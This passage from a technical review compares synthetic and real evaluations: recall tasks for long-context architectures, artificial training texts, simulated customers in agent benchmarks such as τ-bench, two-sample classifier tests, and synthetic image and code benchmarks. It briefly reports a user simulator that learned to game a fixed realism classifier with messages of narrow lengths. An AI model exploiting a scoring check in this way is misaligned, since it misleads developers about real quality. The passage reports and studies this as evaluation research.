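Recall tasks are also popular for comparing architectures, because a small network can learn them in minutes. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Several designs need less computation because they compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size or combine tokens in fixed patterns, and researchers want to know how much this reduces quality.

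In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolution, a design that needs less compute. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The best gated convolutions were up to 2.1 points worse than attention. Tokens that completed a phrase from earlier in the same text accounted for 82% of the difference. For example, if an unusual surname follows "Dr" on the first page, a model should predict it after a later "Dr".

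This was surprising, because gated convolutions had already scored perfectly on synthetic tests of recall. Those tests used a single question after a short list of pairs, while ordinary text requires many recalls, at unpredictable places and from a large vocabulary. Arora and colleagues therefore designed multi-query associative recall. The model reads a series of pairs, such as A 4, B 3, C 6, followed by several keys, such as C, A and B. It then has to give the value for each key. On this task, the gated convolutions had to be much larger than the attention models to do equally well. Hsieh and colleagues took the setup of RULER's multiple-queries task from the same work.

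Designs that were worse at recall in practice had passed the older recall test, so the test was missing something important. The derivation matters because Arora and colleagues used errors on real text to decide what to add.

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) extended the approach in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* with MAD, a set of small tasks that includes recall, recall with noise, selective copying, compression and memorization. They trained over 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that MAD scores correlated with perplexity when each model had the best size for its training budget. This is good evidence that small synthetic tasks can help predict how well an architecture will model language.

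But perplexity is an imperfect guide to how well a model will perform on useful tasks. Allen-Zhu points out that some architectures reach a low perplexity early by memorizing quickly, and then do poorly on complex reasoning. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 similar models and compared their loss (the logarithm of perplexity) with their later HELMET scores on long texts. Loss at the end of the main training explained only 29% of the variation in those scores, and loss after further training on long texts explained 6%.

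### Tasks that need more than one step

Allen-Zhu also objects that recall tasks are too shallow. Small networks with few layers can solve them, so they hardly test what extra layers add. He proposes five replacement tasks and trains a new model on each.

- Depo gives a shuffled set of links between items and asks for the item a certain number of steps after a given one, without writing down the steps between.
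- Brevo gives a network of dependencies and asks for everything that one item depends on, in a valid order.
- Capo measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per parameter.
- Mano requires mental arithmetic with nested operations, using remainders after division by 23.
- Lano requires sentences that follow an artificial grammar with many ambiguities.

His main result on these tasks is about Canon layers, which mix each token's information with that of the three tokens before it. Adding them to a transformer let it follow two to four times as many steps in Depo. In some runs, Canon layers helped greatly with questions of two to 16 steps but made no difference to how quickly a model learned one-step questions. One-step questions are ordinary recall, so a recall task would not have shown the improvement.

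Small recall errors also add up over several steps. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, all eight steps in a chain succeed 92% of the time, and at 95% per step this falls to 66%. Allen-Zhu found that errors accumulated in this way in Mamba2 and two other designs with a fixed-size memory. Even with Canon layers, these models could follow only a half to a quarter as many steps as transformers. The errors came from how the models stored and retrieved the links, not from a lack of memory. Storing $N$ pairs of items from a vocabulary of $V$ takes at most $2N\log_2 V$ bits, which is under 1,700 bits for one version of Depo, while each layer of Mamba2 passes on about 98,000 numbers.

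The evidence that these tasks predict results on real text is less complete. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and some of the synthetic findings reappeared. For example, designs with a fixed-size memory were worse at retrieving facts even from short texts, and Canon layers raised several weak designs to the level of stronger ones. But a standard transformer did about as well without Canon layers as with them, although they had made a large difference on Depo. Removing another component ruined one design's results on Mano and Lano but had little effect on real text.

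Allen-Zhu attributes such gaps to noise and limited training. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on one common benchmark and 9 on another. On two-step questions with three possible answers, every model scored between 30% and 36%, which is what guessing would give. Such scores can neither confirm nor refute a prediction about reasoning. Allen-Zhu reports that early results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on at least ten times as much text, agree closely with those from the synthetic tasks, including a clear advantage for transformers with Canon layers. If these results hold up, they will be much stronger support, because the prediction came before the larger experiments.

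### Training on artificial texts

Developers also train models on artificial long texts, since real ones with reliable answers are expensive to produce. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) studied which artificial texts teach skills that carry over to real ones. They extended the context windows of two models from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and tested them on three tasks. MDQA requires finding one fact in one of many documents, MuSiQue requires connecting a chain of three facts, and SummHay requires identifying which two documents support a statement, often in different words.

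The artificial versions of each task differed in how naturally they expressed the facts and how varied the surrounding text was. The most abstract version contained only lists or dictionaries of random four-letter codes. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B on the real tasks, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-text training | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
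| Random codes | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Most natural artificial text | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Best artificial text | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training on artificial data worked nearly as well as training on real data for SummHay, came fairly close for MuSiQue and barely helped for MDQA. The most natural version of the artificial data was never the best, and on MDQA the model did worse with it than with no long-text training. So text that looks realistic to a person is not necessarily good training data for the real task.

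Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' retrieval heads, which are attention heads that attend mostly to a word in the text when the model writes that same word in its answer. For SummHay, they instead counted heads that attended to the supporting statement. They then checked how many of the heads active after training on real data were also active after training on artificial data. On SummHay, artificial datasets with more overlap gave better scores, with a perfect rank correlation for Llama and 0.82 for Mistral-7B. The correlations for the two models were 0.75 and 0.40 on MuSiQue, and only 0.22 and 0.16 on MDQA. Each correlation is based on fewer than ten datasets, so even the perfect one is weaker evidence than it appears.

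Training on random codes activated many of the right heads, but the model did not use them as well as the model trained on real data did. Zhao and colleagues took the outputs of heads active in both models from the one trained on real data and inserted them into the one trained on random codes. This raised the random-code model's MDQA score from 0.48 to 0.73, while doing the same with randomly chosen heads raised it only to 0.50.

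The heads also differed between tasks. In Llama, the pattern of retrieval heads for MDQA was very similar to that for MuSiQue (0.84, where 1 is identical), but the heads that found supporting statements in SummHay had little in common with either (0.15 and 0.28). SummHay often paraphrases its statements, so exact matching is much less useful there. This may be why random codes, which the model can match exactly, were the worst training data for SummHay.

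### When recall scores predict

The best evidence for recall tests comes from Bertsch and colleagues' comparison of 26 models. They report that RULER, HELMET and a measure of how well a model predicts tokens that depend on distant text all "correlate closely". This seems to contradict Yen and colleagues, but differences between the two comparisons explain much of the disagreement.

The 26 models had the same training data and almost the same size. They differed mainly in details of the attention mechanism that directly affect how well a model finds distant information, such as whether some layers could attend only to nearby text. Their RULER scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 44.7 to 67.7, all well below the maximum. The models in the HELMET study, by contrast, came from many companies and also differed in size, training data and training to follow instructions. Two models with equally good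 recall could therefore differ greatly in their ability to write an answer with citations.

The choice of practical tasks also contributed to the agreement. Bertsch and colleagues left out the parts of HELMET that require long answers because their models were still weak. This excluded the summaries, where CoPE had its largest advantage. HELMET also contains several RULER tasks, so some of the agreement came from this overlap.

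The CoPE results show the same division within a single experiment. On the task with several keys, CoPE scored highest at 64,000 tokens, followed by RoPE and then HardClip. At 128,000 tokens, HardClip scored highest, followed by CoPE and then RoPE. At each length, the three methods ranked in the same order on questions about retrieved passages as on this task. On summarization, however, CoPE remained far ahead at 128,000 tokens, scoring 27.9 against HardClip's 9.3. Three methods at two lengths are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because answering from retrieved passages depends on finding one relevant item among similar ones, while summarizing does not.

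Recall scores are therefore most useful for comparing models when the models differ mainly in how they retrieve information, the test is hard enough to separate them, and the practical task needs the same kind of retrieval. For a lawyer who wants to find one clause among hundreds with similar wording, a test with many competing needles is a reasonable first filter. If the lawyer describes the clause in different words from the contract's, NoLiMa is closer to the task. If the lawyer wants a summary of the contract's risks, neither test helps much in choosing between two models with good recall.

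## AI agents tested with simulated users

Testing a customer-service agent requires a conversation, and a second language model usually plays the customer. A recall test can instead give every model the same fixed question.

### A customer played by a language model

An agent here is a language model that can call software functions to look up or change records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets the company's rules and a set of functions, such as one that cancels an order. GPT-4 plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how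 much each would save. In the instructions, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

A program scores the conversation afterwards. The agent passes only if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass despite a fault. For example, it may have processed the return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's rules.

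GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, passed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. Its chance of passing the same task on all eight of eight attempts was under 25%. The simulated customer's wording varies between attempts because a model generates new messages each time, but the kind of customer stays the same. Agents have improved a great deal since then. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports a score of 98% for the open model GLM-5.2 on telecom tasks.

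The simulated customer suits the agent partly because developers train both models on similar text and train both to be clear, polite and helpful. The way Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks also contributes. Each task needed exactly one correct outcome, so they drafted the instructions, ran an agent based on GPT-4-turbo, read the conversation and removed any ambiguity, repeating until none was left. They acknowledge that this may have biased the tasks. The resulting customers want something definite, described in terms a language model can follow. Real customers may be undecided, omit information the agent needs, or lose patience and leave.

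### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in 165 tasks, following written instructions, and had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could compare people with each other as well as with the models.

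The people wrote much less than GPT-4o did when it played the customer. They used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and included a polite word in only 15%, compared with 49%. In one task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number. The participant typed only a name and a postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o explained in full sentences that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add bags to that booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different trip.

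To measure faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues compared the rate of each such feature in the simulation, $M$, with its rate among people, $H$:

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

By this measure, GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 out of 100. They averaged the features into four scores, for communication style, amount of information given, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. A fifth score compares the ratings that people and models gave the service afterwards.

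The sixth compares the agent's success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated a *calibration error*,

$$\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|s_b-h_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at level $b$, and $s_b$ and $h_b$ are the agent's success rates there with simulated and human customers. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six scores, with the calibration error converted so that 100 means no error.

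| Customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 0.096 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 0.339 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.192 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, though it was still far below the human figure. But the index combines whether the simulated customer behaves like a person with whether the agent does as well with it as with real people. A company that wants to predict its agent's success rate needs only the second measure, which makes up a sixth of the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved very unlike the participants, yet its calibration error was no larger than that between groups of people. GPT-3.5-turbo had a slightly higher index than Claude but four times the error. Many of the differences in style therefore hardly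 affect the agent's score.

The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers, and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer everything at the start and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. The agent's success rate fell below 63.6% with each of the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the models' poor grasp of the instructions, not to greater realism.

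The same doubt applies to the participants. If one misreads the instructions or forgets one of three requests, the database ends up in the wrong state, and the program counts this against the agent. Real customers act on their own wishes, so they have no instructions to misread. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out careless role-playing. In a check by one of the researchers, 34 of the 36 conversations it accepted were sound. Smaller mistakes in the role-playing may remain and could explain part of the 14-point gap.

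### What the automatic score measures

Participants also reported whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers were largely unrelated to the automatic score. They judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes.

The program may have been right in some of these disagreements. A customer sees only the conversation, and may leave satisfied even though the agent changed the wrong order. Some of the disagreement in the other direction probably comes from correct refusals. When participants reported that company policy had prevented the agent from helping, the program had passed the agent 81% of the time, since refusing was the right outcome. Still, ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same whether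 the agent had passed or failed, so a company would learn little about customer satisfaction from the pass rate.

Asking a language model for the ratings doesn't solve this. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower.

### Four countries and eighteen tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters by keeping GPT-4o as the agent and changing only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a difference that large for an improvement in the agent.

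They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate on these tasks was 50.0% when GPT-4o played the customer. The table shows the results with human customers, and its calibration errors are in percentage points.

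| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulation got the average almost exactly right for one American group and was over 10 points too high for the other. The gap between the groups remained significant after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap reached 19 points, although only 22 participants of that age spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant. The cause of the American gap cannot be determined from this study, because participants were selected by both race and the dialect they said they mostly used, and they may not have typed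 in that dialect.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones, and decided who was at fault. The agent alone was to blame in 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. The customer alone was to blame in 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. Some of the human customers' errors, such as vague requests, would also occur in a real shop. Others come from having to role-play with somebody else's shopping list.

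### Hard tasks and moderately hard tasks

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulated customers made the agent look too good. For the American participants, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. The way they chose the tasks explains part of the difference between the two studies' results.

The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then selected three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The hardest level therefore had a simulated success rate of exactly 0%, so the agent's success rate with real people could only be the same or higher. It was 30.8%. But some of these tasks probably failed all five simulated runs by chance. A task that succeeds on 20% of runs fails five times in a row about a third of the time, because $0.8^5\approx0.33$.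 If all success rates were equally common among the original tasks, those with no successes in five runs would succeed on about one in seven of their next runs (14%). Chance in the selection could therefore account for nearly half of the apparent underestimate.

Chance does not explain the result for moderately hard tasks. Where the agent succeeded in three runs out of five, it should succeed in about 57% of new runs, but with people it succeeded in only 39.0%. Only three tasks are at that level, so one unusual task could be responsible.

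A later experiment in the same study confirms that the levels are unstable. Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks after telling the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the new instruction, but under the same assumption about success rates, about 11 would change level by chance alone.

The two studies agree better on overall averages. The agent's success rate with all the American participants was 45.2%, about 5 points below the simulated figure. Zhou and colleagues used all 165 tasks and set the levels by averaging over all their simulators, which makes their comparison steadier. The two studies also tested different agents, so the sizes of their gaps can't be compared directly.

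Each study compared people and simulators using a single main agent. The studies therefore test whether an agent scores similarly with simulated and real customers, but not whether both kinds of customer would rank different agents the same way. *J-tau* gives some reason for concern about rankings. On its shop tasks, Kimi-K3 scored 49% and the largest Qwen3.5 model 85%, but on another Japanese version of the benchmark both scored 69%. The second version had fewer failures caused by the simulated customer, which *J-tau* links to differences in that customer's instructions. The versions may differ in other ways too, but a developer's choice between these two agents could depend on which version they used.

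### Text that a language model finds familiar

Simulated customers also differ from people in how predictable their writing is to another language model. A team at Stanford University found this while training HumanLM, a model meant to imitate how particular people respond. Wu and Khatua describe the experiment in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* They trained one model on 10,000 responses written by a language model and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same method and computing power. Each model wrote several responses, a program scored how close each was in meaning to the target response, and training made the closer ones more likely. The score rose steadily on the synthetic responses but barely moved on the real ones. The synthetic results alone would have suggested that the method worked.

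To explain this, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each kind of text was to Qwen3-8B, an open model. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, they calculated the average log-probability

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

An average of −0.7 means that the model typically gave the next token a probability of about 50%, and an average of −3 means about 5%. Responses by GPT-4o-mini, which comes from a different company, fell in the same high range as Qwen's own. Real responses to Reddit posts covered a much wider and lower range. For instance, some mocked the poster, which the synthetic responses rarely did.

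Wu and Khatua conclude that training on synthetic responses keeps a model within the narrow range of text that all language models tend to produce. This fits the method, which can only reinforce responses that the model already sometimes writes. Some attempts will come close to a typical language-model response, but if the target is a sarcastic remark that the model would almost never write, every attempt misses and the scores give little guidance.

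The score may also have stayed flat because people react to the same post in different ways, so even a perfect imitation of Reddit users in general would seldom match the one response chosen as the target. The failure was specific to that combination of data and score, since training on real responses later worked somewhat better with a different score. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether a response had the right stance, emotion and aims. Their trained model averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with about 10 for the untrained model.

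Familiar text can distort tests as well as training. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models write test sets for machine translation and mark the answers. Each model's style showed in the texts it wrote and raised its own scores enough for every model to rank itself first. But *Silencer* (2025) found that model-written tests tended to underrate some models. Seshadri and colleagues' results also show no advantage for an agent when the same model played the customer, since the GPT-4o agent did better with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer than with GPT-4o. Familiar text is a plausible reason why agents find simulated customers easy, but these experiments don't measure how much of the gap it explains.

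### Making simulated customers more realistic

The easiest remedy is to tell the simulated customer to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and show doubt and frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% in people, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the less polite simulated customer reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for the other two groups.

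*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates customers who ask for services the company doesn't offer, go off topic, get angry or send half-finished messages. On τ-bench, customers who went off topic reduced GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 45.5% to 39.5%, while angry customers made almost no difference. Nine annotators preferred these simulations to a simpler version about 70% of the time, but nobody compared them with real customers. The researchers also reran any conversation in which the customer didn't give all the necessary information, so even the difficult customers always gave it eventually.

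*ConvApparel* (2026), which studies simulated users of recommendation systems, found that simulators based on real conversations were more realistic than those given only instructions, even when the recommendation system behaved in unfamiliar ways. All of the simulators were still distinguishable from real people.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator, UserLM-2.0, on real chatbot conversations. They then rewarded it for conveying its whole task and for producing output that a classifier labelled as coming from a real user. When they kept the classifier fixed, the simulator learned to write messages within a narrow range of lengths that the classifier always labelled as real, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps. They counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended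 properly, avoided basic faults such as copying out the task, and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. For UserLM-2.0, 46% of conversations were valid, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator and 80% for real conversations. However, a detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's output gave it an average probability of only 9% of being real, down from 25% before the reward training. The real conversations were ordinary chats without databases or company rules, so the result may not carry over to customer service.

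A simulator that imitates people well in one setting can do poorly in another. In a test of HumanLM, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with responses from three models. HumanLM's response was the closest match 41% of the time, more often than either of the other two. Yet the version of HumanLM trained on Reddit opinions had the lowest User-Sim Index of all 31 simulators when it simulated customers in τ-bench.

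The most direct check is whether an assistant that improves with simulated users also improves with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a language model playing the user earned higher rewards from that simulated user. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points), which is no better than chance. The gain also did not carry over to simulated users that the assistant had not trained with. Developers can therefore catch some of these failures by testing with a second simulator before they pay for the smaller trial with people that Zhou and colleagues recommend.

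## Detecting that test data differ from real data

Developers who have some real data can check whether the synthetic data differ from them without running the method they are testing. To learn whether the difference changes their conclusion about the method, they need to run it on both. Even a large difference may not change the conclusion. Some of the simulated customers in the previous section wrote very differently from people, yet an agent's success rate with them was close to its rate with people.

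### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A common way to look for differences is to train a classifier to tell real items from synthetic ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a procedure in which the tester collects equal numbers of each, labels them by source, shuffles them and sets some aside. The tester then trains the classifier on the remaining items and measures its accuracy on the ones set aside. If the real and synthetic items come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be near 50%.

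According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), when the two datasets do not differ, accuracy still varies by chance, following a roughly normal distribution with variance $1/(4n)$ for $n$ test items. The standard deviation is therefore 5 percentage points with 100 items and 1.6 with 1,000. An accuracy of 58% on 100 items could easily be due to chance, so the test misses many real differences in small samples.

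A high accuracy also gives a minimum size for the difference. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same item. Let $A$ be the set of items that the classifier labels as real, and let $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ be the shares of real and synthetic items that fall in it. The balanced accuracy $a$ is the average of the classifier's accuracy on real items and its accuracy on synthetic ones:

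$$a=\tfrac12\big[P(A)+1-Q(A)\big]\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(A)-Q(A)=2a-1$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Falling in $A$ is one such event, so the distance is at least $2a-1$. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same inequality. For example, a classifier that labels 95% of real items but only 15% of synthetic items as real has a balanced accuracy of 90%, so the distance is at least 0.8.

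The accuracy has to be balanced because a classifier that labels everything as real is right 90% of the time if 90% of the items are real. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, which doesn't show that the synthetic data differ from the real data. The tester should also allow for sampling error. If a classifier scores 90% on 500 real and 500 synthetic items, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 88%, which implies a distance of at least 0.76.

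An accuracy of 50% does not prove that the distributions are close. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) explains that the inequality becomes an equality only for the best possible classifier. A tester who gets 50% may have used too small a network, too little training data or the wrong inputs.

Two one-day generators from the section on trading rules, a trending one with $\phi$ at +0.1 and a reverting one with $\phi$ at −0.1, show how much a classifier's inputs matter. Single daily returns from the two have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier given one return at a time can do better than chance. The best classifier given two successive returns checks whether they have the same sign, and is right 53.2% of the time. A classifier given a year of returns that estimates $\phi$ and checks its sign is right about 94% of the time.

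### Why matching averages is weaker

Developers often check a generator by comparing summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, with those of the real data. A classifier can use differences in these statistics and in many other features, so matching a few statistics is an easier test to pass. The two one-day generators, for example, have the same average and variance.

Two datasets can have the same correlations, as well as the same averages and variances, and still be very different. Suppose the return on one share is normally distributed, and a coin toss decides whether a second share has the same return or its exact opposite. The averages, variances and correlation are then the same as for two independent shares. But the two shares' moves are always the same size, which almost never happens with independent shares, so the total variation distance between the two distributions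 is 1. A method that predicts the size of one share's move from the size of the other's would be perfect on the linked shares but useless on independent ones.

### Large differences that do no harm

The size of the distance does not show whether a difference matters to a method. Suppose real prices have two decimal places, with every last digit equally common, and a simulator rounds its prices to one. A classifier that labels every price ending in zero as synthetic correctly labels all the synthetic prices and 90% of the real ones. Its balanced accuracy is 95%, so the distance is at least 0.9, but the rounding hardly affects a trader's profits. For pairs of returns from the two one-day generators, the distance is only 0.064, yet switching generators reverses which trading rule makes money. The next section explains what a small distance does guarantee about a method's error.

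In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (October 2026), Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk had a language model describe each of 10,400 real photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, then gave the descriptions to four image generators. Many of the resulting 32,200 images were photorealistic, but a neural network learned to separate real from synthetic images almost perfectly.

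They then trained 90 image classifiers of 14 broad types on synthetic images alone and measured their errors on new synthetic and real images. For each generator, classifiers that made fewer errors on synthetic images tended to make fewer on real ones. For the generator with the strongest linear relationship, a linear fit explained 92% of the variation in error on real images.

As with the recall tests for language models, the agreement would be weaker among similar classifiers. If errors are normally distributed, about nine in ten pairs of classifiers would rank in the same order on synthetic and real images. If the classifiers' errors on synthetic images varied only a third as much, with the same scatter around the line, the proportion would fall to about three in four.

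The images alone do not guarantee that a classifier's error will be similar on synthetic and real data. To show this, Odunlami and colleagues trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Its error was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images but 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training would not produce such a classifier, but a developer with only synthetic test images could not have told it from a good one. Odunlami and colleagues attribute the usual agreement between the two errors to the way neural networks generalize, but why the agreement is so strong remains an open question.

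A simpler experiment shows that the direction of a difference can matter more than its size. It started with real and synthetic points spread over the same disc, with a boundary between two classes, and gradually moved the synthetic points away. When the synthetic points moved across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training data and the error on real points jumped to the level of guessing. When they moved along the boundary, the typical error stayed well below that level even after the two sets of points no longer overlapped, although individual runs varied widely.

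### Comparing candidates on both kinds of data

The direct way to find out whether a difference matters is to run the same candidates on both kinds of data. This tests both score transfer (similar scores) and rank transfer (the same order). If $R$ is a candidate's score on real data and $S$ its score on synthetic data, then for candidates A and B

$$S_A-S_B=(R_A-R_B)+\big[(S_A-R_A)-(S_B-R_B)\big]$$

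The bracket is the difference between the two candidates' changes in score. If the synthetic data raise or lower every score by the same amount, the bracket is zero and the order stays the same, however large the change. The order reverses when the bracket favors the trailing candidate by more than the leader's real advantage, so it reverses most easily when the candidates' real scores are close.

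Another October 2026 study, *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues), found one case of each kind when comparing programs that detect objects in drone photographs. The first test measured how well four systems detected debris on roads in 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. An image generator made the synthetic images by adding debris to real drone footage, and people checked each one. The second test measured how well four detectors found vehicles and pedestrians in 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public collection, and 446 synthetic images made for a company. The scores below are out of 100 and show F1 for the debris test and average precision, a standard score for object detectors, for the vehicle and pedestrian test.

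| Test | System | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| Road debris | LocateAnything-3B | 51.8 | 39.5 |
| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| Vehicles and pedestrians | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| Vehicles and pedestrians | RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| Vehicles and pedestrians | YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
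| Vehicles and pedestrians | YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

Scores on synthetic data did not match scores on real data in either test. In the road debris test, every system scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, but the ranking stayed the same because the weaker systems lost more. Gemini ranked first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each set of images. The ranking of the other three is less certain, since chance could explain the differences between them on at least one of the two sets.

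In the other test, every detector scored higher on synthetic images, but the gains varied widely. RF-DETR gained 20 points and Faster R-CNN gained 6, so Faster R-CNN, which had led RF-DETR by 1.3 points on real images, fell from first place to last. The other three detectors kept their order. Zhi and colleagues did not estimate the uncertainty of these scores, and only about two points separated the best and worst detectors on real images, so the order there may also be partly due to chance.

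The winner may also have changed for reasons other than the images being synthetic. The synthetic images showed fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending, while VisDrone consists of general street scenes. All the detectors had been trained on VisDrone images, so the real test images were also closer to their training data. Real photographs of fires and water rescues might have changed the ranking too.

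Zhi and colleagues separately compared the company's synthetic images with real photographs of the same five kinds of scene. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real photographs of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones. The synthetic images also had far too few small objects. The size cutoff was set so that a quarter of the objects in the real water-rescue photographs fell below it, but only 0.35% of those in the synthetic versions did. Small objects are generally harder to detect, which may help explain the higher scores, though the study did not test this.

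The debris test again shows that real and synthetic images can match on an average and still differ in ways that affect a model's results. The real images contained 5.49 pieces of debris on average and the synthetic ones 5.51. Yet Rex-Omni's false detections rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image, while the number of pieces it correctly found hardly changed.

### Constructed and real programming tasks

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) found a much larger drop in scores for computer code. Seven language models had to fill in Python classes, which are units of code that combine data with the functions that use them. 100 of the classes came from the ClassEval benchmark and 400 from real open-source projects. The models passed about 84–88% of the tests on ClassEval and 25–34% on the real classes. They date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well score higher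 on both.

People wrote ClassEval's tasks by hand, so it is not synthetic in quite the same sense as the other examples, and it has no formal generator whose assumptions anyone could inspect or change. However, ClassEval uses self-contained tasks, and that choice can favour a model just as a built-in trend favours a trading rule.

Rahman and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap:

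- Familiarity with the code made little difference. Half the real classes came from an older collection that developers often use for training, and half from projects created after the models' training data ended. Pass rates on the two halves were similar.
- The length and complexity of the code the models wrote explained only a small part of the gap.
- The gap was about as large among classes with few links to other code as among classes with many.
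- The automatic tests covered 93% of the possible branches in ClassEval code but only 59% in real code. Adjusting for coverage reduced the estimated gap by just 3–4%.

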